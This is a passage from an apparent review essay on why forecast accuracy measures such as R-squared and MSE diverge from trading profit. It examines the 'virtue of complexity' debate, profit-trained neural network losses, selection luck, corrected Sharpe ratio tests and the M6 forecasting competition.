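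The accuracy and trading figures are therefore not reliable evidence that WaVeFuse can predict share indices. A fairer test would smooth the data again each day, using only the prices available by then, and score the forecasts against actual prices. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) uses this approach for a similar wavelet method, and proves that filtering the whole series once would let later months affect earlier ones.

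## Timing the US stock market: negative R-squared with positive trading returns

Finance researchers often judge forecasts of the US stock market by their out-of-sample R-squared, the proportional reduction in squared error relative to a simple benchmark. A negative value means the benchmark had the smaller squared error. But a trader who takes larger positions on larger forecasts can make money from a model with a negative R-squared.

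### When the position follows the size of the forecast

Suppose a trader holds $f$ units of the market when the forecast is $f$, selling short when it is negative. Let $R$ be the market's return above the risk-free rate. The strategy earns $fR$, or $E[fR]$ on average. The forecast's MSE is $E[R^2]-2E[fR]+E[f^2]$ and the zero forecast's is $E[R^2]$, so the R-squared against the zero forecast is

$$R^2_{\text{oos}}=\frac{2E[fR]-E[f^2]}{E[R^2]}.$$

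In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) call $E[f^2]$ the strategy's leverage because it measures how large the positions are. R-squared is negative whenever leverage exceeds twice the strategy's average return, even if that return is positive.

If monthly returns are measured in standard deviations, with $E[fR]=0.05$, $E[f^2]=0.25$ and $E[R^2]=1$, R-squared is $0.10-0.25=-0.15$, although the trader gains an average of 0.05 a month. If the size of the positions is unrelated to the size of the market's moves, the strategy's standard deviation is about 0.5 and its annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.35. As with the Bitcoin forecasts, R-squared is negative because the forecasts are too large. Dividing every forecast by five raises R-squared to +0.01 and leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

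The negative R-squared is still a useful warning for traders who subtract a penalty for risk, because their payoff rises as MSE falls, as it did with the interest-rate forecasts. With a penalty of $w^2/2$ for a position $w$, the full-sized positions are worth $0.05-0.125=-0.075$ a month, and positions a fifth as large are worth $+0.005$. The Sharpe ratio doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the positions.

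A positive average return does not prove that the trader can time the market either, because

$$E[fR]=E[f]\,E[R]+\text{cov}(f,R).$$

If the market rises by 0.1 standard deviations a month on average, a trader who forecasts +0.5 every month produces exactly the numbers above by always holding half a unit of the market. Researchers therefore estimate the strategy's alpha relative to the market. In this literature, the information ratio is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the returns that market exposure does not explain. The MADL studies use the same name for a different ratio.

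### What a small positive R-squared is worth

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, found that many regressions forecast returns better than the historical average did once they were subject to weak restrictions, such as requiring coefficients to have sensible signs. The gain in accuracy was small but still worthwhile for an investor who weighs average return against variance.

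To see why, write the market's excess return as $\mu+x+\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is its long-run average, $x$ is the part that the investor can predict and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The investor holds $(\mu+x)/(\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$ units, where $\gamma$ measures dislike of risk. Let $S$ be the Sharpe ratio of buying and holding, and let $R^2$ be the share of the variance that $x$ explains. The investor's average excess return is then

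$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2},$$

compared with $S^2/\gamma$ for an investor who ignores $x$. The corresponding Sharpe ratio is the square root of the fraction. With an annual $S$ of 0.37 and an $R^2$ of 14.6 per cent, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.137+0.146}{0.854}}\approx0.58.$$

An $R^2$ of 14.6 per cent is very high for stock returns, but much smaller values matter too. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.37 is about 0.107 a month. With a monthly $R^2$ of only 0.5 per cent, the investor's average excess return rises by 45 per cent, and the annual Sharpe ratio given by this formula rises from 0.37 to 0.44.

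The formula somewhat overstates the Sharpe ratio. It averages the squared Sharpe ratios available in good and bad periods, but leaves out the extra variability in returns that comes from taking larger positions in some years than in others. If $x$ is normally distributed, the strategy in the first example would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.47 over its whole history, rather than 0.58.

A bigger limitation is that the investor must know the true relationship between the predictors and returns. Estimation errors make the forecasts more variable and can push R-squared below zero. In an earlier version of the paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson showed that even a genuine predictor with a stable coefficient is quite likely to perform poorly out of sample for a long time.

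### How estimation errors lower R-squared

Kelly and colleagues worked out what happens when an analyst estimates many coefficients from few observations. In their theory, many predictors each explain a little of the next return, and the analyst uses least squares to fit $c$ coefficients per observation. Once $c$ exceeds 1, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and the "ridgeless" method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

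In their main numerical example, the predictors are uncorrelated, the noise has a variance of 1 and the predictable part of the return has a variance of $b=0.2$. The average return and leverage are then

$$E[fR]=b,\quad E[f^2]=b+\frac{c}{1-c}\qquad\text{for }c<1,$$

$$E[fR]=\frac bc,\quad E[f^2]=\frac bc+\frac{1}{c-1}\qquad\text{for }c>1.$$

| Parameters per observation | Average return | Leverage | R-squared | Sharpe ratio per period |
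|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +17% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.20 | -67% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 9.20 | -733% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | -75% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.13 | -8% | 0.05 |

The strategy makes money on average in every row, although R-squared is negative in all but the first. R-squared and the Sharpe ratio also rank the rows differently. With ten parameters per observation, R-squared is the second highest because the forecasts are so small, but the Sharpe ratio is the lowest.

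Analysts can reduce these errors with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $z$ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training loss. Shrinking the coefficients lowers both the average return and the volatility. Kelly and colleagues prove that when the model includes every relevant predictor, the penalty that maximises R-squared also maximises the Sharpe ratio. An analyst with such a model can safely choose the penalty by squared error, but would be wrong to require a positive R-squared before trading. If the model omits relevant predictors, the best penalties for the two measures can differ, and a trader who doesn't mind risk would prefer no penalty.

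Large models look bad in the table because the small models there already contain all the relevant information. In practice, a small model leaves some of it out. Kelly and colleagues show that, under certain conditions and with the best penalty, adding parameters to an incomplete model raises both R-squared and the Sharpe ratio. They call this the virtue of complexity.

### Twelve thousand parameters and twelve months of data

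"The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction" tests its theory on monthly returns of a broad index of US shares from 1926 to 2020, using 15 predictors that include dividend yields, inflation, the Treasury-bill rate and the previous month's market return. Goyal and Welch had compiled most of these predictors for a 2008 study. They found persistently negative R-squareds and concluded that such models would not have helped investors time the market.

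Kelly and colleagues turned the 15 predictors into as many as 12,000 random Fourier features. To make each pair of features, they drew a random weight for every predictor, doubled the weighted sum of the predictors, and took the sine and cosine of the result. Repeating this 6,000 times gives 12,000 nonlinear functions of the same 15 predictors. They then forecast the next month's return using a ridge regression without an intercept, trained on the latest 12, 60 or 120 months. They repeated the procedure with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the results.

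With 12 months of data and almost no penalty, R-squared fell sharply as the number of features approached 12 and recovered as more were added. The average trading return rose until the model had about 12 features and then stayed nearly flat, while volatility fell. The Sharpe ratio therefore rose, generally exceeding 0.4 in the largest models. The table compares the 12,000-feature model with linear regressions on the 15 original predictors.

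| Training window | Model | R-squared | Annual Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Linear, no penalty | -9,764% | -0.11 | -0.16 |
| | Linear, heavy penalty | -3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months | Linear, no penalty | -96.6% | 0.00 | -0.07 |
| | Linear, heavy penalty | -0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
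| 120 months | Linear, no penalty | -26.6% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| | Linear, heavy penalty | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The linear model with a heavy penalty and 12 months of data is the clearest example of a profitable model with a negative R-squared. Its R-squared was 4.4 percentage points below that of the 12,000-feature model, but their Sharpe ratios were almost the same. Nearly all of the R-squared gap comes from the scale of the forecasts. If position sizes were unrelated to the size of market moves, optimally rescaling the forecasts would give the two models R-squareds of about 1.7 and 1.8 per cent.

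The table is weaker evidence for using complex models. At both longer windows, the 12,000-feature model had a lower Sharpe ratio than the penalised linear model, though its information ratio was about twice as high. The paper's introduction describes 0.47 as an improvement over buy-and-hold, but in the table 0.47 is the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. The information ratio of 0.31 is the better measure of timing.

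With about 90 years of data, these ratios have a standard error of about 0.11, so 0.31 is unlikely to be pure chance. The 12,000-feature strategy rarely sold short, and it reduced its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. Forbidding short positions raised its Sharpe ratio from 0.47 to 0.54.

### Nagel's explanation: momentum

Twelve monthly observations seem too few to reveal how 15 slow-moving predictors affect returns, and Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that they did not. He shows that the model with a negligible penalty is close to a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen.

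When a regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar the predictors are today to their values in each past month. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity of two months is approximately

$$\exp(-2d^2),$$

where $d$ is the distance between their predictors. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and only 0.14 at a distance of 1. (Kelly and colleagues also rescale the features within each window, which changes the formula slightly.)

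With a century of data, this method could find earlier periods when dividend yields and interest rates resembled today's, and average the returns that followed. With only 12 months of data, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because most of the predictors change slowly, so recent returns get the largest weights. When the predictors are volatile, every past month is less similar to the current one and all the weights shrink, so the strategy takes smaller positions. Nagel argues that this is why the strategy cut its holdings before recessions.

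He imitated the strategy with a rule that needs no regression:

$$f_t=\frac{0.05}{\sigma_t^2}\sum_{k=1}^{12}\frac{13-k}{78}\,R_{t-k+1}.$$

The latest month gets a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on. The variance $\sigma_t^2$ is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past year.

A model could behave like this because it had detected momentum in the data, so Nagel tested this explanation by changing the data in two ways. First, he added noise to the returns that made rises tend to reverse. A model that learned from these returns should stop following momentum. Second, he kept the real returns but scrambled the predictors by randomly flipping the sign of each unexpected monthly change. This removes much of the information in the predictors but preserves how slowly they move and when they are volatile. The table gives information ratios, with t-statistics in brackets.

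| Data | 12,000 features | Momentum rule | 12,000 features, allowing for the momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) | 0.10 (0.9) |
| Returns that reverse | -0.19 (-1.8) | -0.43 (-4.1) | -0.07 (-0.6) |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) | 0.09 (0.8) |

The simple rule did better than the 12,000-feature model on the actual data and accounted for about two-thirds of the model's alpha. Scrambling the predictors reduced the model's information ratio by only about a tenth, which is hard to explain if its profit came from information about future returns in the predictors. Nagel acknowledges that scrambling preserves the predictors' volatility, which might itself help to forecast returns.

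The reversal test is less decisive. The model's loss is not quite statistically significant, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 10 per cent a month, about twice the market's, which would make any pattern harder to learn. But noise alone would push the expected alpha towards zero, while a fixed momentum rule would produce a loss.

Nagel also calculated how much a 12-month regression could earn in theory. With 12 observations, the regression can estimate coefficients along only 12 directions in a 12,000-dimensional space. In a setting like Kelly and colleagues' numerical example, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.017, and only about 0.10 even if returns contained no noise. This calculation assumes that the predictors are uncorrelated and equally informative, but the 12,000 features all come from 15 variables and overlap heavily. If the useful information lies in a few directions,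 a short sample could capture more of it than Nagel's calculation implies.

The momentum strategies also stopped working. Nagel finds that almost all of their gains came before the 1970s.

### The reply and the other objections

Kelly and Malamud (2025, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or evidence. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters per observation, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the method restricts those parameters. According to Kılıç (2026, *Virtue or Mirage?*), Kelly and Malamud argue that performance rises with the number of parameters only when the useful signal has the right strength and structure.

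They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones, and the trading gains disappeared. That would suggest the real predictors contain useful information. Nagel objects that these artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the volatility timing that he thinks produced much of the profit. When he used scrambled predictors that kept the changes in volatility, most of the profit remained.

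Other critics focused on how the experiment measured performance. Berk pointed out that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 separate strategies. When Buncic averaged the 1,000 forecasts first and then measured the performance of the combined forecast, performance no longer improved steadily with complexity. Kelly and Malamud answer that averaging many small models creates one large model, so Buncic's simple models become complex once they are averaged.

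### The missing intercept

The original regressions had no intercept, the constant that normally captures the market's average return, so the random features had to capture it. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) added an intercept and subtracted each feature's average. The forecasts then tracked the average return in the training window over a wide range of penalties, and the model's timing ability disappeared.

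This explanation overlaps with Nagel's. The average of the past 12 monthly returns is a momentum signal with equal weights instead of declining ones. Guo and colleagues find that this average accounts for the model's success before 1975 and its failure afterwards.

They also prove that when no feature has any predictive power, the best ridge penalty is infinite, which reduces every slope to zero and leaves only the intercept. A model with thousands of parameters can therefore behave like a simple one. By their measure of effective complexity, a regression with 1,000 features and an enormous penalty has about one free parameter, while an ordinary regression with 15 features has 16.

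Without a penalty, the error falls as the number of features grows far beyond the number of months, even when there is nothing to predict, because the forecasts shrink towards the average. A falling MSE therefore doesn't prove that a larger model has found a signal. In the tests on actual returns, the historical average still had the lower error.

Kılıç found a similar problem with exchange rates. He applied the 12,000-feature method to eight currencies against the US dollar, using economic fundamentals as predictors. The average R-squared across the currencies was never above zero, whatever the penalty or training window. One set of predictors nevertheless produced a portfolio with an annual Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.40 when trained on 120 months. Adding an intercept removed that profit. The strategy had mostly been holding currencies that tended to rise, like the trader who always forecasts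 +0.5.

The intercept made little difference to the 12-month portfolio, which had no significant profit. One set of predictors gave significantly smaller forecast errors than a no-change forecast for the Australian dollar, Swiss franc and Japanese yen, with or without an intercept.

### Statistical and economic rankings across many models

Many of the stock-return models that Cenesizoglu and Timmermann compared had a higher MSE than a constant forecast but still improved an investor's portfolio. *Lost in Translation* (2024) cites their study as one of several showing that the link between accuracy and economic value is "often very fragile".

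The models earn positive trading returns despite a negative R-squared partly because they forecast volatility as well as average returns. Suppose the market's expected return is 0.5 per cent every month, but its standard deviation alternates between 3 and 6 per cent. An investor with a constant position has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.37. An investor who divides the expected return by the variance holds four times as much in the calm months and has a Sharpe ratio of 0.46. Both use the same return forecast, so their MSE is the same. A model can therefore be valuable to an investor even if its return forecasts are no better than the historical average.

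*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* proposes testing predictors by their trading results from the start. Each month, the trader subtracts a predictor's average so far from its current value and holds the market in proportion to the difference. The trader reverses the position if the strategy has lost money so far, and scales it by its past volatility. When returns are predictable, these strategies have positive alphas on average while the out-of-sample R-squared remains negative, so the alphas are better at detecting predictability. Subtracting the average also prevents a predictor that is always positive from earning money simply by keeping the trader in a rising market.

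## Fifty US stocks: training a model on profit itself

The most direct way to fix the mismatch between forecast error and profit is to train a model on the money its trades would make. The network outputs positions instead of forecasts, and training adjusts its weights to raise profit or the Sharpe ratio. MADL and GMADL partly do this, because they score a forecast by the return from trading on it. A full profit criterion can also include trading costs and how a portfolio divides its money among shares.

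### Early comparisons in the Canadian market

Bengio (1998), in *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, the working-paper version of a 1997 article, compared the two approaches on 35 large Canadian companies. Each month a small neural network gave every share a score, and a trading module turned the scores into portfolio weights. In one version, Bengio trained the network by MSE to predict each share's return over the next three months. In the other, he trained the network and the trading module together to maximise the portfolio's growth after costs:

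$$C=\sum_t\left[\log\Big(\sum_i w_{t,i}\,g_{t,i}\Big)+\log\Big(1-\sum_i c_i\,|w_{t,i}-w'_{t-1,i}|\Big)\right].$$

$w_{t,i}$ is the fraction of the money in asset $i$, and $g_{t,i}$ is the asset's growth factor, such as 1.02 for a 2 per cent return. The second term subtracts trading costs, where $c_i$ was 1 per cent for shares and $w'_{t-1,i}$ is the previous month's weight after prices have moved. Each month's costs depend on the previous month's weights, so the model has to be trained on the whole sequence of trades.

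Over six test years, buying and holding returned 6.8 per cent a year, the network trained on MSE 9.7 per cent and the one trained on profit 14.2 per cent. The figures for the two networks are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6 points, but those reflect only the random starting weights. If the gap between the two networks' annual returns had a standard deviation of 8 points, its six-year average would have a standard error of 3.3 points, and the 4.5-point lead would be 1.4 standard errors.

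Bengio changed the trading module as well as the training loss. The MSE-trained network used a module with thresholds he had set by hand, while the profit-trained network used a smooth module with nine learned parameters. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the better module.

A later comparison by Chapados and Bengio (2002), *Cost Functions and Model Combination for VaR-based Asset Allocation using Neural Networks*, gave a different answer. It used two kinds of network to divide money among 14 sectors of the Toronto market. One kind forecast returns, which were then fed into a standard portfolio formula, and the other chose positions directly to maximise profit after costs. Averaged over all 48 hyperparameter settings, the forecasting networks did better, with t-statistics above 3. In half of the settings, a profit-trained network that also took its own previous recommendations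 as input did better (t = 2.0). The only firm conclusion the paper drew was that profit-trained networks were much more sensitive to their hyperparameters.

Even those t-statistics are too high, because the main test treats its 8,976 observations (48 settings times 187 months) as independent, although all 48 networks traded the same market in the same months. If their results had been perfectly correlated, a t-statistic of 3.5 would shrink to 0.5.

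Moody and Saffell (2001), in *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement*, used no forecasting model. Their earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, proposed training on profit, on the Sharpe ratio, or on a "differential" Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes a running estimate of the ratio. Oddly for a training target, the Sharpe ratio can fall after a very large gain, because the gain also raises the standard deviation of returns, which the ratio counts as risk. For a ten-year record that averages 1 per cent a month with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, adding one month with a gain of 40 per cent lowers the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.250 to 0.248.

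It can also be slow to optimise. Dorion and Bengio (2003), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on a Portfolio Management Training Criterion*, found that the ratio rose very slowly during training, and their computer ran out of memory when they used more than 1,164 options on five shares.

### Four profit losses for 50 companies

Kar, Rajakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Learning Stock Trading Strategies Through Profit Guided Loss Functions*, applied the idea to 50 companies in the S&P 500. The network produces an output $O_i$ between -1 and 1 for each share every day. The sign says whether to buy or sell short, and the size sets the fraction of the money:

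$$V_i=\frac{|O_i|}{\sum_j|O_j|}.$$

Outputs of +0.5, -0.3 and +0.2 would put 50 per cent of the money into buying the first share, 30 per cent into shorting the second and 20 per cent into buying the third. An optional "hold" output $H$ keeps some of the money in cash. Position sizes change smoothly with the outputs, so these losses have a usable slope, which MADL lacks.

Write $s_i$ for the sign of $O_i$, $\Delta_i$ for the next day's change in share $i$, and $M$ for the largest $\Delta_i$ that day. The four losses are

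$$L_1=-\sum_i V_is_i\Delta_i-H,\qquad L_2=1-\sum_i V_is_i\frac{\Delta_i}{M}-H,$$

$$L_3=1-\sqrt{\sum_i V_i\Big(\frac{\Delta_i}{M}\Big)^2+H^2},\qquad L_4=1-\frac{\sum_i V_is_i\Delta_i}{\sum_i V_i\Delta_i}-H.$$

Only $L_1$ is always lower for the right trades than for the wrong ones. The table shows each loss for two shares with half the money in each.

| Loss | Changes +2 and -1: right trades | Wrong trades | Changes -1 and -2: short both (right) | Buy both (wrong) |
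|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | -1.5 | 1.5 | -1.5 | 1.5 |
| $L_2$ | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 | -0.5 |
| $L_3$ | 0.21 | 0.21 | -0.58 | -0.58 |
| $L_4$ | -2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

$L_2$ fails only when every share falls, which is rare with 50 shares. $L_4$ fails whenever the weighted average change is negative, which could happen on nearly half of all days. $L_3$ produced the study's best results, even though it removes the sign of the changes by squaring them, so a network cannot learn from it whether to buy or to sell short.

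The code may differ from the printed formula, which has no sign function. Kar and colleagues replaced a sign function with a smooth curve to make training more stable, and this raised one network's $L_3$ profit in 2023 from 5 to 39 per cent. The change should have had no such effect if the code used the printed formula.

The changes $\Delta_i$ are not profits either. In one version, $\Delta_i$ is the change in a share's daily return. A share that gains 5 per cent today and 3 per cent tomorrow then has a change of -2 percentage points, so $L_1$ favours selling it short, which loses 3 per cent. In the other, $\Delta_i$ is the change in price in dollars. A 1 per cent rise in a $1,000 share then counts five times as much as a 10 per cent rise in a $20 share, although the $20 share earns ten times as much per dollar invested.

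The hold output also causes a problem because keeping everything in cash lowers $L_1$ by 1, while changes in daily returns are usually a few hundredths at most. Several networks trained on $L_1$ or $L_2$ with this output made exactly zero profit. Kar and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned to avoid losses by not trading, but the formula rewards holding cash whether or not the network predicts a loss.

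### Returns near 50 per cent

Kar and colleagues tested each network on 2021, 2022 and 2023, using the year before each test year for validation and all earlier data for training. They compared the networks with buying and holding one share of each company, and with five reinforcement-learning methods, which learn a trading policy by trial and error. The table shows profits in per cent, and its last five rows are for networks trained on $L_3$ with price changes.

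| Strategy | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 36.1 | -20.6 | 27.8 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 41.6 | 2.8 | 27.3 |
| TD3 (reinforcement learning) | 41.6 | -17.6 | 41.0 |
| Crossformer | 48.6 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| TimesNet | 46.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| DLinear | 50.9 | 53.9 | 39.1 |
| P-sLSTM | 8.5 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoformer | 5.6 | 4.8 | -0.0 |

Kar and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 50 companies. The shares rose 36 per cent in 2021, against about 27 per cent for the S&P 500. That would help any strategy that bought them, but it cannot explain Crossformer's gain of 51 per cent in 2022, when the group fell by 21 per cent. On a second portfolio of 30 medium-sized companies in 2023, Crossformer gained 27 per cent, about half as much.

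The paper mentions no trading costs or fees for borrowing shares to sell short. Borrowing large US shares is usually cheap, but daily trading may not be. If each purchase or sale cost 0.05 per cent of its value, replacing the whole portfolio every day would cost about 25 per cent of the portfolio's value a year. The paper does not report how much the networks traded.

Kar and colleagues trained each network ten times and reported the run that did best on the validation year. This is a fair way to choose a run, but it does not show how much the runs differed. For each test year, the main results also use the better of the versions with and without the hold output, though a trader could not have known in advance which would do better. DLinear earned 50.9 per cent in 2021 with the hold output and 4.2 per cent without it. In 2022 it earned nothing with the hold output and 53.9 per cent without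 it. The results for Crossformer and TimesNet do not depend on this choice, since both earned between 46 and 52 per cent every year without the hold output.

Crossformer's results are suspiciously consistent. The three annual figures lie within 2.8 percentage points of each other, although the market rose strongly in two of the years and fell sharply in the other. If Crossformer's annual returns had a standard deviation of 15 per cent, three years would fall that close together only about 1 per cent of the time. With the hold output, TimesNet's reported profit is 49.31 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, which looks like a copying error.

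The study also has no network trained on forecast errors for comparison, so even if the returns are real, they cannot show that training on profit works better than training the same network on MSE and trading on its forecasts.

### Errors that change a trade and errors that do not

Dessain (2023), in *Improving the Prediction of Asset Returns with Machine Learning*, kept the forecast but changed how much each error counts. Suppose a share gains 1 per cent. A forecast of +3 per cent has a squared error of 4, and a forecast of -0.5 per cent has a squared error of 2.25. The second scores better on MSE, although only the first has the right sign.

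Dessain had already criticised error measures in a 2022 review of 190 articles. According to Macrosynergy's *Measuring the value-added of algorithmic trading strategies*, he also generated 980 series of trading returns from models of 28 large US shares and found no significant correlation between MSE, RMSE or MAE and the trading results. If he pooled the shares, this result is less surprising, because volatile shares produce larger errors however good the model is.

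Dessain's most successful custom loss multiplies the squared error by 2.5 when forecast and return have opposite signs. In the example, the forecast of -0.5 per cent then has a loss of 5.6 and ranks below the forecast of +3 per cent. In a preprint of the 2023 paper, he trained networks on 105 US and European shares and tested them from 2016 to 2020, with trading costs of 0.10 per cent per trade. He scored them by the D ratio, which compares a strategy's risk-adjusted return with that of buying and holding the same share, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. The average D ratio was 0.217 for networks trained with MSE and 1.585 for those trained with the custom loss.

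More than half of that improvement could come from trading less. Dessain's strategy held a share unless the forecast fell below -0.20 per cent, so a network that always predicted zero would hold the share and score about 1. His loss also pulls forecasts towards zero when a share is about equally likely to rise or fall, because a smaller forecast reduces the extra penalty for a wrong sign. Trading less cannot explain the whole improvement, because the network trained with the best custom loss scored above 1 with less risk than buying and holding.

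Dessain used no validation set, so he picked the best loss on the test data. The result depends heavily on the multiplier. With a multiplier of 2.5, the difference from MSE has a p-value of 0.0000004, but with 2.25 it is 0.065. Both p-values were calculated as if the 105 shares were independent, although they rose and fell together in events such as the crash of March 2020.

### The best of 100 lucky strategies

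The main objection to using profit as a criterion is that it depends so much on luck. A model can have a good year without any skill, and a researcher who tries many models and keeps the most profitable tends to keep a lucky one. By Lo's formula, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill, tested for one year, roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 such strategies, if they are independent, has a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average.

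| Skill-less strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | Expected best, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.02 |

Variants of one model usually make similar trades, which reduces the effect. If every pair of strategies has a correlation of $\rho$, the expected best is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so with $\rho = 0.5$ the best of 100 would average about 1.8 after one year. Kar and colleagues tested six networks with four losses, two kinds of price change and an optional hold output, which gives 96 results for each test year. Luck in choosing among them only partly explains the good results, because $L_3$ with price changes did well in all three years.

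Selecting by profit can also miss a skilled strategy. Suppose one of the 100 strategies has a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the other 99 have no skill. After one year, the skilled strategy has the best result only about 8 per cent of the time. After ten years, this rises to 73 per cent.

Choosing models by forecast error works somewhat better than choosing them by profit. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed, detecting a given skill from the sign strategy's profit takes about 57 per cent more data than detecting it from the correlation between forecasts and returns. Correlation ranks models in the same order as MSE does once the forecasts are rescaled. But choosing by correlation would still find the skilled strategy only about 12 per cent of the time after one year. The short test and the number of candidates reduce the chance of finding it more than the choice of criterion does.

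Chapados and Bengio dealt with the problem by combining networks with different hyperparameters, giving more weight to those that had done well so far, instead of choosing one at the end. For researchers who do choose a single model afterwards, they recommend White's test of whether its result is better than the best result luck alone would produce among that many models.

### Correcting a Sharpe ratio for errors in the forecasts

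A strategy chosen in advance raises a separate problem if it trades on estimated forecasts. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, ask how valuable a set of predictors would be to someone who knew the true expected returns given those predictors. A conventional test uses the returns of the strategy built on the fitted model and ignores the difference between that model's forecasts and the true expected returns.

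For a trader who holds $f$ units of an index when the forecast is $f$, the correction to the average profit is simple. Let $m$ be the true expected return and $R$ the actual one. The ordinary profit $fR$ averages $fm$. Barendse and Cheng replace it with

$$fR-f(f-R)=2fR-f^2,$$

which averages $2fm-f^2=m^2-(f-m)^2$. If $m=1$ and the forecast is 10 per cent too high, the ordinary profit is 1.1, an error of 10 per cent. The corrected one is $2.2-1.21=0.99$, an error of only 1 per cent. The corrected profit is also the reduction in squared error behind the R-squared against a zero forecast, so squared error reappears inside a measure of trading performance.

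They correct the average squared profit in a similar way, using an estimate of how returns vary together, and calculate the Sharpe ratio from the two corrected averages. The forecasts always come from a model fitted to earlier data. In simulations, a conventional test that should wrongly reject the true Sharpe ratio 5 per cent of the time rejected it in up to 54 per cent of cases for market timing. The corrected test wrongly rejected it in 4.5 to 7.4 per cent of cases.

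Barendse and Cheng then applied both tests to US shares from 1987 to 2021. They used nine forecasting methods, all trained on squared error with hyperparameters selected by MSE. Each method's forecasts determined how much of the S&P 500 its strategy held. The conventional test rejected a Sharpe ratio of zero for all nine strategies, and the corrected test rejected it for six. The table shows six of the nine methods. NN stands for neural network, and the number after it is the number of hidden layers.

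| Method | Sharpe ratio, conventional | t | Sharpe ratio, corrected | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.455 | 2.55 | 0.442 | 3.59 |
| NN1 | 0.613 | 2.78 | 0.665 | 3.24 |
| NN2 | 0.492 | 2.50 | 0.487 | 1.78 |
| NN3 | 0.589 | 3.06 | 0.588 | 2.36 |
| NN4 | 0.512 | 2.57 | 0.496 | 1.75 |
| NN5 | 0.521 | 2.64 | 0.505 | 1.80 |

The three networks that lost significance have almost the same Sharpe ratios as before, but larger standard errors. The correction does not always weaken the evidence, as the simple regression shows.

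Beating zero is an easy test for these strategies, because simply holding the S&P 500 gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.608. None of the nine significantly beat any of the three passive benchmarks under either test. The correction also doesn't account for selection by luck, so a researcher who reported the best of 100 strategies would still need to adjust for having tried the other 99.

The same forecasts did much better at choosing between shares. Barendse and Cheng also bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. Five of the nine methods significantly beat all three benchmarks under both tests, and NN1 had a corrected Sharpe ratio of 2.17, before trading costs. Its out-of-sample R-squared for individual shares was only 0.33 per cent, the highest of the nine. Across the methods, R-squared had a rank correlation of about 0.89 with the conventional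 Sharpe ratio of these portfolios, compared with 0.23 for S&P 500 timing. Measuring both over the same period strengthens the correlation, but squared error ranked the models well here, where profit depended on differences between shares.

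## The M6 competition: accuracy and investment results of the same teams

Most studies of forecast error and profit have to assume how a trader would use the forecasts, as Leitch and Tanner did for Treasury bills. In the M6 competition, the forecasters made that choice themselves. From March 2022 to February 2023, teams competed for $300,000 in prizes by submitting both forecasts and a portfolio for the same 100 assets. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Announcing the M6 Forecasting Competition* (2022) listed the relationship between forecast scores and investment performance among the questions the contest could address.

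In their preprint, *The M6 forecasting competition*, the organisers Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) found almost no relationship between teams' forecast accuracy and their investment results. The abstract of the 2025 journal version still reports a "limited connection" between forecasts and investment decisions.

### What the teams submitted

The assets were 50 shares from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold assets such as shares or bonds and trade like shares. Before each of twelve four-week rounds, a team gave five probabilities for every asset, one for its return landing in each fifth of the 100 returns ranked from lowest to highest. It also gave each asset a portfolio weight, negative for a short position. The weights, ignoring signs, had to add up to between 0.25 and 1, and the rest of the money stayed in cash.

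If a team submitted nothing new, the organisers reused its previous entry. Of the 163 teams that entered from the first round, only 26 submitted a new entry in every round, and 39 never updated their first one.

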